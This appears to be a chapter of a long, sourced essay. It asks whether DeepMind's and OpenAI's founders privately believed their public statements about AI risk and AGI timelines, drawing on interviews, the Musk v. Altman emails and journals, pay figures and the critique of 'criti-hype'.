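Mustafa Suleyman came closest to admitting a tactical motive. In a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast has many listeners who worry about AI, he said that the "obsession with superintelligence" had been ineffective with people in policy circles, who heard about machines taking over and decided that the subject was not for them. He thought such talk was premature even in 2015, 2018 and 2020, and that it "isolated people that we wanted to get on our side". Talking to national security officials about misuse had worked, he said. He also said that all his life he had met with "pessimism aversion", his name for people's reluctance to hear gloomy forecasts, and had felt like "the weirdo in the corner".

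That is almost exactly what we would expect if the guarded reading were right. But he was explaining his conduct eight years later, when worry about AI had become respectable and having kept quiet for tactical reasons looked better than having been wrong. In the same interview he also gave a simpler explanation, that he was "not in the AGI intelligence explosion camp", meaning those who expect an AI to improve itself rapidly and escape human control. He thought this picture treated software too much like a person. He worried mainly that open access to powerful AI would give small groups, or even individuals, the power of states.

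His book *The Coming Wave*, which came out that month, mostly follows this second line. According to the book's site, its central subject is "the containment problem", the difficulty of keeping control of powerful technologies. The threat he calls existential is to nation-states, according to an online *Book review* that also found him vague about what failure would look like. So the book is a smaller reversal of his 2015 remarks than its alarming tone suggests. He had told the London audience that people would direct AI and limit its capabilities, according to Consumerist's *Google: Calm Down, Artificial Intelligence Research Won’t Lead To Robot Revolution* (2015). By 2023 he doubted that they could contain it, but he was still thinking mainly about what people would do with it.

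His other statements that year are harder to reconcile. He had signed the extinction statement, as a contributor noted in *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* (Leong, 2023). In September he told MIT Technology Review that existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction" from "like 101 more practical issues" (Confino, 2023, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*). In the same interview he said he wanted limits on AI that rewrites its own code, and suggested licensing such work, as with the handling of anthrax. He told 80,000 Hours that he gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade". If that was his estimate, existential risk was hardly a distraction. He may have meant that the debate distracted officials from rules they could write now, but he put the point much more harshly to a general readership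 than to listeners who shared the worry.

By December 2025, when he was running AI at Microsoft, he was raising the danger of runaway AI himself. He told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He called this "a novel position in the industry", so he was also using caution to promote Microsoft.

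### What "decades" meant

The case that Hassabis spoke more reassuringly than he believed rests largely on his differing timelines for AI. At a news conference about DeepMind's game-playing software, he said that people were "many, many decades away" from any AI they needed to worry about, according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. Bell reported that he used a similar phrase at the British Museum in November 2015. But in a later interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, according to a transcript from Versolexis, he said that when DeepMind started in 2010 "we predicted it would take around 20 years". He added that the field was "pretty much on track" and that AGI was not really closer than he had expected.

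If he held that forecast throughout, he would have been expecting AGI about 15 years after his British Museum lecture, which is hard to call "many decades". But he told Stebbings that the forecasts came from Legg's blog posts, and he may have adopted them only after events seemed to confirm them.

Suleyman explained the phrase differently. In December 2016 he told a London technology conference that general AI might be 20 years away. He said that when DeepMind's people gave such figures they meant "so far out, we can't really measure it", as quoted in Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), whose headline mistakenly gives him Hassabis's title. If so, "decades" was a polite way of saying that they did not know. That explanation is honest enough, but an audience that hears "many decades" will take it as a forecast and relax.

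Hassabis's public estimates of the time to AGI then shortened quickly. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT became popular, he gave Time an interview for *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, which described his concerns as "growing". In May he said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", according to Fortune (2023). Three years later he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 possible, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports.

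| Date | Speaker | When human-level AI or AGI might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| November 2015 | Hassabis | "many decades away" |
| December 2016 | Suleyman | Perhaps 20 years |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | A few years, "maybe within a decade" |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | Around 2030, possibly 2029 |

His signature on the extinction statement is weaker evidence of a change than it may seem. The statement gives no date for AGI, so someone who expected it in 2060 could have signed, and he had already called the concerns valid in 2015.

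### Perhaps they just said what they thought

The rival explanation is that the hedges were these people's real opinions, which changed as the technology did. Experts who had no part in DeepMind also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In January 2016, DeepMind unveiled a machine able to beat a professional at the board game Go. Two weeks earlier, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist, and other leading researchers had expected it to take another ten years. Hinton had also believed that general AI was decades away, and said in 2023 that he had shortened his estimate. The progress of the previous few years surprised him, and it could have surprised Hassabis too.

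ChatGPT's release in late 2022 makes the two explanations hard to separate. It gave people new evidence that AGI might be near, and it also made the subject less embarrassing to discuss. A founder would have become more outspoken in 2023 whether he had been hiding his fears or had only just acquired them.

Suleyman went on calling existential risk a distraction after the ridicule had faded, which is some evidence that much of his 2015 dismissal was sincere, even if he also found it useful. Legg, by contrast, had written down both his fear and his worry about a panic years before the milder joint statement, which suggests that the statement played down his fear. Hassabis is the hardest of the three to judge. By his own account of what he told Musk and Gates, his calm public manner was partly deliberate, but nothing he said in these years shows that he privately expected AGI much sooner than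 he told his audiences.

### An insider's account from 2026

Jacob Coxon trained AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning. In a September 2026 post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly" thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade was out. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear.

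Coxon gave up Anthropic shares to say this, leaving the company two months before they would have become his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the site that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI and had been at Anthropic for only four months. Giving up the shares is reasonable evidence that he was afraid himself, but weaker evidence that the executives were, because he was reporting their fears second-hand.

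Several people who knew the labs backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If this is right, the founders, as the most senior employees, would be the most concerned. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers there shared it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace "frankly terrifying".

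The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Fortune (2026) criticised him for naming no leaders who should step down. He also quoted no private remark by an executive, so nobody could check his claim about softened language against a particular person's words. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, answered that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

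The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that fears of extinction were decades old and not a corporate stunt, but that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to "hype up their product", according to the transcript at openparliament.ca. He and Coxon could both be right, since an executive may exaggerate to investors and sound moderate in a newspaper.

All of this is weak evidence about 2015. Coxon was a teenager then, Anthropic did not exist, and his three years inside the labs began after ChatGPT. Wang and Turner knew DeepMind, but they were describing what researchers felt recently, not what its founders felt a decade earlier. The replies to Coxon came in a rush after his post had spread, so they are less independent than nine separate resignations would have been. They do show that frightened people in AI labs can sound measured in public for years, which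 makes it somewhat more plausible that Hassabis or Legg did so. But a founder who had been afraid since 2011 and one who became afraid in 2022 could both sound like the executives Coxon described. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing what the founders wrote to each other at the time.

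## Did they say the same thing in private?

OpenAI's founders mostly did. They wrote to one another that AGI might kill everyone or make one person a dictator, much as Altman and Musk had said in public. They were less open with the public about how soon they thought AGI might come, how much money one of them hoped to make, and why they were giving their research away. Most of the messages about danger went to Musk, who was paying for the lab and was already frightened. Very little private correspondence from DeepMind has become public.

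### How the emails became public

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024. On 5 March OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing a few of his old emails to show that he had accepted its need for far more money and knew it might not share all its science. Musk filed a new complaint in federal court that August. Filings in the case made many more messages public, and in December OpenAI (2024) released a longer set of its own. A forum post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects what both sides had published by then. Extracts from Brockman's private journal became public in January 2026. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April, and Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the exhibits from its first days.

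Musk and OpenAI have both quoted selectively from their private exchanges. In one filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. According to the notes of that September 2017 call, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he was asking how to turn the non-profit into something philanthropic that was also a company. OpenAI's summary quotes Musk's plan to "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but omits the end of his sentence, "but this will change quickly", which appears in the full email. The founders also kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email.

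These are the private documents that say most about belief, with what each writer wanted from the reader.

| Date | Writer | Reader | What the writer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to November 2015 | Altman | Musk | Money, time and public support |
| January 2016 | Hassabis | Musk | A rival lab to rethink its plans |
| January 2016 | Sutskever | Musk, Altman and Brockman | Little, as he already had the job |
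| March 2016 | Brockman | Musk, then a magazine | Approval and good press |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Musk and Brockman | Money for hardware |
| August to November 2017 | Brockman | Himself | Nothing |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Musk and Altman | Different terms, without losing either man |
| January 2018 | Brockman | Musk | To keep him involved |

### Altman's emails to Musk

Altman first suggested an AI lab to Musk in May 2015 and sent him a plan on 24 June. The lab would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest kind of future. The plan also said that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a safety board, beginning with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he offered to write a rule into the bylaws that the lab needed its board's consent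 to release technology that might endanger humanity, and to mention the rule in the researchers' contracts.

He was asking a lot of Musk at the time. In June he wanted Musk to help govern the lab, support it publicly and perhaps visit every month, and he mentioned a planned letter on regulation. By Field's account, he asked Musk in the October email for a $100 million commitment and another $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The offer of bylaws came the next month.

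The emails should make a reader only slightly more confident that Altman was sincere, because someone who wanted Musk's support might have written all of this without being worried about AI. Altman did not invent the fear for these emails, since he had published a much bleaker version early in 2015, before the first of them. But Musk had been warning about AI in public since the previous August, so Altman may still have known what Musk wanted to hear. The promises also committed Altman to little, because the lab did not exist yet and he would sit on the board that gave consent.

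### Hassabis's warning about openness

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis told Musk in an email that open-sourcing AI, which means letting anyone copy and use the code, would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem". He called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous" and said it might increase the risk to the world. OpenAI blacked out the sender's name when it released the exchange, but a copy from the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis.

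Hassabis included a link to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, and Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever summarised the post's argument for them. If AI at some point improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then OpenAI would, by publishing everything, make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

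Sutskever did not dispute this. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

Weeks earlier, Altman had told an interviewer that AI should be "made freely available to everyone". Sutskever sent his email to colleagues who had already hired him, so he had little reason to pretend. It is good evidence that he took the danger seriously and that he valued openness partly as a way to recruit. OpenAI quoted the email in a March 2024 post to show that Musk had known it might stop sharing its science, but the quotation in the main text ends just before the words about recruitment.

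The founders did tell the press that openness might not last. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote in a draft reply that this was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. The fact-checker also asked whether spreading AI widely was humanity's best protection against malicious AI. Brockman wrote that many equally capable systems could keep a bad actor in check, but added "I wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk approved both replies. These answers matched the private view on safety and left out only the point about recruitment.

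Hassabis had a commercial reason to object, since he would have liked a rival to give up openness if it was helping them hire. But he was much more alarmed in the email than in public, where two months earlier he had been calling human-level AI "many decades away". He gave no date in the email, so it does not show that he privately expected AGI any sooner.

There is little else from DeepMind's side, because no lawsuit has opened its files as Musk's lawsuit opened OpenAI's. *The control key* (Readly, 2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes one earlier conversation. Hassabis met Musk at a conference in 2012 and later visited his rocket factory, where Musk told him in the canteen that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness in case of a war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats,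 since machines could become superintelligent and surpass people. If the account is right, Hassabis was raising the danger two years before Musk did in public. But the account was published eleven years later, and Hassabis was talking to a rich man who went on to invest in DeepMind.

### How soon they expected AGI

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said only that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. In private, its founders made guesses. In February 2016 Musk, who was also a donor, thought that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever disagreed, telling him that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas".

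By July 2017 Sutskever was excited too. He wrote to Musk that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if someone had the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. Together, these estimates implied a chance of AGI between 2023 and 2025, far sooner than anything OpenAI had told the public.

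The email was also a request for money. Sutskever wanted the lab to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, at a cost of up to $12 million plus running costs. He thought that AGI would eventually need less than $10 billion in hardware. He was just as hopeful about other problems. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an AI system, to be solved by the end of August, neither of which happened. The email looks more like an optimist's honest forecast than a story made up for a donor, although optimistic forecasts also help raise money.

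### The "Honest Thoughts" email

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that OpenAI would need billions of dollars, and they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, he wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman both signed. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record.

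Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

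They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for being ready to sweep the question of who would control AGI "under the rug". They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who see no safety problem because they do not really believe they will build AGI.

This email is some of the best evidence of belief in the archive, because the writers expected to lose something by sending it. They said they had kept quiet for fear of losing both men as partners. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He had been withholding his usual quarterly $5 million since August, so the donation they were risking had already stopped. They also stood to gain power if Musk had less of it, but they offered in the email to give up their shares and make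 themselves "easily firable".

In that email, they feared that one man would control AGI, rather than that nobody could control it, but they raised extinction elsewhere. In the September call with Musk, Sutskever suggested defining the mission as to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". On 31 January 2018, trying to persuade Musk to stay, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. He thought OpenAI should put more effort into safety to keep it, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He seems to have thought extinction was possible and to have seen safety work as an advantage over other labs.

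In his reply to "Honest Thoughts", Altman did not answer the question about his motives. He wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 6 November, in a discussion that Brockman recorded, he told his two colleagues that if they would not be happy with the non-profit, "let's figure out the b-corp", meaning a company with a public-benefit purpose. He may have changed his mind in those six weeks, or cared more about keeping his colleagues than about the structure. He was not talking about AI risk on either occasion, but the difference between the two statements is a reason to be cautious about what he told Musk.

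### Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote his journal for himself, and Musk's lawyers made it a central part of their case. In the best-known entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The date is uncertain. Local News Matters gives August 2017, but *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) places the entry just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. That suggests late September, when he and Sutskever sent Musk word that they would like to keep the non-profit. The Republic quotes another entry from that year, in which Brockman wrote that "Making the money for us sounds great and all".

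Brockman testified in May 2026 that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. By then his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, and he had paid nothing for it. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and he had not.

Brockman also worried in the journal about being dishonest. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers took such passages as proof of a hidden plan. OpenAI replied that the passages show Brockman deciding not to make a promise he might break, and that he never accepted the terms Musk had demanded.

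Brockman's journal is much stronger evidence that he wanted to be rich than that he feared AI. In the entries OpenAI published, he wrote about money, control and honesty but expressed no fear of AI. The company would have had some reason to publish an entry that did, if it had one. But it was answering accusations about the non-profit, not about safety, and it published only extracts, so the omission counts against him less than it would in a complete diary.

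In August 2018, Altman told Musk, who had left the board but was still giving some money, that he did not currently plan to take shares in OpenAI's new company. "I'm not doing this for the money anyway," he wrote. He added that he might want shares if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI.

### What Musk wrote to people he was paying

As the main donor, Musk had less need to impress the others, which makes his private messages better evidence of what he believed. In November 2015 he told Altman that he would give the lab time he would otherwise spend on Tesla and SpaceX. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". That April he asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to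 sell OpenAI an early supercomputer. He told Huang that OpenAI's aim was safe AGI and that he hoped they were not "paving the road to hell with good intentions", an odd thing to tell a supplier unless the worry was real.

Musk also gave OpenAI about $38 million, but Brockman still doubted him. In the November 2017 entry, Brockman recorded a talk with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, about how a non-profit could raise billions. According to the entry, Musk was not going to risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If he really thought AGI would arrive first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question is fair, but it shows at most that Musk had other priorities too. Much of Musk's private fear was about DeepMind winning, which makes that fear hard to separate from rivalry.

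### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk's case depended partly on the claim that Altman had only pretended to share his fear of AI. In his *Complaint* of August 2024, Musk accused Altman of "preying on Musk's humanitarian concern about the existential dangers posed by artificial intelligence". He alleged that Altman's promise of a safe and open non-profit was "hot-air philanthropy" and "the hook for Altman's long con".

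OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control. In September 2017 he had his money manager register one, named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, and he left OpenAI in February 2018 after the others refused his terms. In 2026 OpenAI added that Musk had surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. The emails support much of this account, but the others did not refuse immediately. Field's list of exhibits includes a table of shares proposed by Brockman and Sutskever that would have given Musk 51.2%.

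None of this rebuts the charge that Altman feigned concern, because a donor who wants to control a company can still be deceived. Musk's wish for control also does not show that his own fear was false.

At the trial, Molo tried to show that Altman was dishonest in general. Former board members testified that they had removed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." The board members' testimony makes his emails to a donor somewhat less convincing, although it was about his dealings with the board, not his views on AI. Altman also told the court that he and the others had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any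 one person", which matches what he had said at the launch in 2015.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

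So no court has ruled on who was sincere, and a full verdict might not have done so either. Musk said he had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Whether Altman kept those promises would not show whether he feared AI. SecurityWeek reports that the judge had also told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of the technology.

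Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was less cautious. "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" he asked in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. "It's power." The emails partly support him, at least about Musk. In April 2016 Musk drafted a statement for the *New York Times* saying that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no "one company or person" would control AI. Seventeen months later he asked for initial control of OpenAI.

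## Was the talk of danger a way to win researchers and money?

OpenAI's founders used their mission to recruit. They discussed doing so in emails before the launch, and the mission helped them hire people whom Google and Facebook had offered far more money. But they mostly emphasized openness and a good cause, and said much less about danger. People who feared AI gave OpenAI little money compared with what it later got from commercial deals. The broader charge that any talk of extinction advertises AI's power is harder to test.

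### The launch as a job advertisement

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, noticed the recruiting purpose of OpenAI's announcement within days. Higginbotham (2015), in *Here’s Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*, reported his view that one could read it as a manifesto or as a recruiting advertisement. Thompson picked out a sentence near the top: "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." He wrote in his summary for Stratechery (2015) that OpenAI had launched with "high minded talk" but was "best understood through the lens of business".

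On the podcast Exponent, Thompson and his co-host James Allworth asked whether the mission was just a "strategy credit", Thompson's term for a decision that makes a company look good and requires little sacrifice. A lab with nothing to sell lost little by giving away its research.

Thompson was right to pick out that sentence, which was already in a draft of the opening that Musk sent Altman on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote above the draft, adding that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that". The previous sentence in Musk's draft included the words "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", which had become "the work is difficult" when OpenAI published the post.

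Musk was being unfair to Brockman. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman had told him on 22 November that the messaging mostly needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Brockman also hoped to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company winning, and thought this neutral stance was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk himself wanted the post to appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits.

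So the founders did intend the launch post to help with recruiting. But Musk's draft did not mention extinction, or any harm except the concentration of power, and only half a sentence of the published post was about the damage AI could do. Brockman had offered to broadcast "a stronger message", but they settled on a measured one. A few weeks later, Sutskever remarked privately that openness was useful for recruitment, which also suggests that openness was the main attraction.

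Talk of danger may have helped less directly, through Musk's fame. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI*, reports that Altman later called Musk a "talent magnet and attention magnet" for the young lab. In the lab's early days Musk was well known for his warnings about AI, but he was better known for cars and rockets, which would also have impressed engineers.

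*Wired* argued that same December that the project also served Musk's and Altman's own companies. Altman told Higginbotham that OpenAI's researchers would get data from Tesla and Y Combinator's start-ups, and those firms could use whatever tools the researchers published. In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left to run Tesla's AI work, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk helped recruit him. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer showed jurors an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI". This is decent evidence that Musk put his other companies first by 2017, but it does little to explain why he helped found the lab two years earlier.

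### What the mission was worth in salaries

OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make all of them "massive counteroffers". He thought they were "all motivated by the mission", but wanted to raise their pay to show that the lab would look after them. The next day OpenAI gave each of them another $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore every other offer.

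On 21 February 2016 Brockman emailed Musk to ask for advice about pay. He listed what OpenAI was offering and what some of its researchers and candidates could get elsewhere.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's offer, without start-up shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook | $275,000 | About $975,000 less |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares | $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus | $500,000 less |
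| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, $600,000 of it in shares | $275,000 | $490,000 less |
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 if he negotiated | $275,000 | Roughly none |

The biggest difference is also the least certain, because Facebook had made Zaremba its offer verbally and never put it in a letter. The founding researchers also got more than their salaries. Each received a 0.25% interest in every batch of start-ups that Y Combinator funded while they were at the lab. Brockman valued such shares cautiously, taking off 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell them. By his method, a 0.12% interest that would be worth about $750,000 in eight years was worth $125,000 at the time:

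*$750,000 × 0.8⁸ ≈ $125,000*

At that rate the founders' 0.25% was worth about $260,000 a year, bringing their total pay to roughly $535,000. Zaremba would then have given up about $715,000 a year, and Schulman nothing. Goodfellow, whom Brockman was offering the founders' terms, would have given up about $230,000 a year.

In the *Wired* feature *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, Zaremba called the late offers "borderline crazy" and put them at two or three times his market value. If he meant the $1.25 million, his market value was about $420,000 to $625,000, close to his OpenAI pay with shares included. He said the money put him off because he felt it was meant at least as much to prevent OpenAI's creation as to hire him.

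The mission was worth a lot of money to a small lab. Closing a pay gap of $500,000 a year for ten researchers would have cost OpenAI $5 million a year. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, found from OpenAI's tax filing that it spent about $11 million in its first year.

The same figures suggest that the recruits believed in the mission, since a researcher who thought it empty would have found the money much harder to refuse. But the pay cut is evidence of the recruits' beliefs, not the founders', and it doesn't show that the recruits were afraid. According to the *Wired* feature, OpenAI offered them the chance to do research without concern for products or quarterly earnings, and to eventually share most of it with anyone. Metz describes the pitch to idealists as two promises, to share much of the work and to avoid creating technology that could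 endanger people. Someone who cared only about sharing would have taken the same pay cut as someone who feared for humanity.

Sutskever was both a founder and a recruit, so his choice is more informative. "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI," he told Metz, and Brockman mentioned in his email the numbers that Google "threw at Ilya". But Sutskever was still very well paid at OpenAI, which gave him more than $1.9 million in 2016, including a signing bonus.

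OpenAI could not rely on the mission for long either. In February, Brockman had asked Musk whether to tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough to accept the pay cut. "Let's go higher," Musk answered, because either they got the best people in the world or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Goodfellow joined in March, and by the end of the year OpenAI had paid him more than $800,000, again including a signing bonus. That total was more than a full year's pay at Google. He returned to Google after 11 months. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist whom OpenAI had paid $425,000 for about half a year, left with two colleagues to found a company.

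### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI said at its launch that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. In the November emails, Musk told them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. "This is real," he wrote, and he promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

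In 2024 OpenAI said that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of about $135 million, or 13.5% of the $1 billion pledged. According to ccstartup, Mark Harris of TechCrunch reached a similar total from tax filings, at most $133.2 million up to 2021. Musk claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million, but in April 2026 he testified that it was $38 million "in strict monetary terms". That is about 4% of the roughly $900 million he would have owed under his promise to cover whatever part of the billion others didn't give.

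Musk told the court that he had lost confidence in the team and had also contributed his reputation and ideas. The announcement warned readers not to expect the money to be spent soon. Still, Musk chose the figure for how it would sound, and the researchers weighing offers from Google in December 2015 could not have known that.

Fear did bring in some of the money. Musk was frightened himself, and he told the jurors that concern about safety was one reason for making OpenAI a non-profit. In 2018, after he had stopped his regular donations, the lab tried to raise $100 million and raised slightly less than half. Altman said they were running it "on a shoestring", according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was among the donors that year and also funded research on AI risk.

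Commercial partners offered far more than donors. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million, a $50 million discount that exceeded everything Musk gave. In 2019, the year OpenAI created a company that could pay limited profits to investors, Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times all the donations combined. Spreading fear would therefore have been a poor way to raise money, although the donations kept the lab running until it had something to sell.

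### Fear as advertising

A more general theory is that warning about a technology's power also advertises it, whether or not anyone asks for money. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims but predicts terrible results instead of wonderful ones. He was complaining mainly about academics and journalists. AI executives gave critics a more unusual example, because they were warning about their own product.

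The best known of these warnings was the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023. The following month the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that criticises the editorial. The editors thought such talk encouraged investment, weakened calls for regulation and let a small group of technologists dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on the harms of existing systems, questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential, invested heavily in it and then warned of its dangers.

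Swoboda and colleagues point out that the signers included academics, politicians, philanthropists and people from civil society, many of whom had nothing to sell. This partly answers the charge of domination. But executives can benefit without being a majority, because an independent professor's signature may make an executive's warning more convincing, whatever either of them intended.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. In ordinary hype, people rush to invest before an opportunity closes, then soon lose interest when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the distant future. Because nobody can check these promises now, they keep attracting money and belief. Venture capitalists also gain an ethical role by backing projects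 that claim to protect humanity, since a risky bet can then look like a duty.

This fits some of the language of 2015 quite well. A lab that says human-level AI is "many decades away" creates no expectations that it could soon fail to meet. But the argument is theoretical, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not measure whether the talk affected funding. He also describes AGI as lacking "technical feasibility", which was easier to assume in 2015 than it is now. Some of the founders also made predictions that people could check. Legg had given dated odds for human-level AI, and in 2017 Sutskever told Musk that within three years AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming contests.

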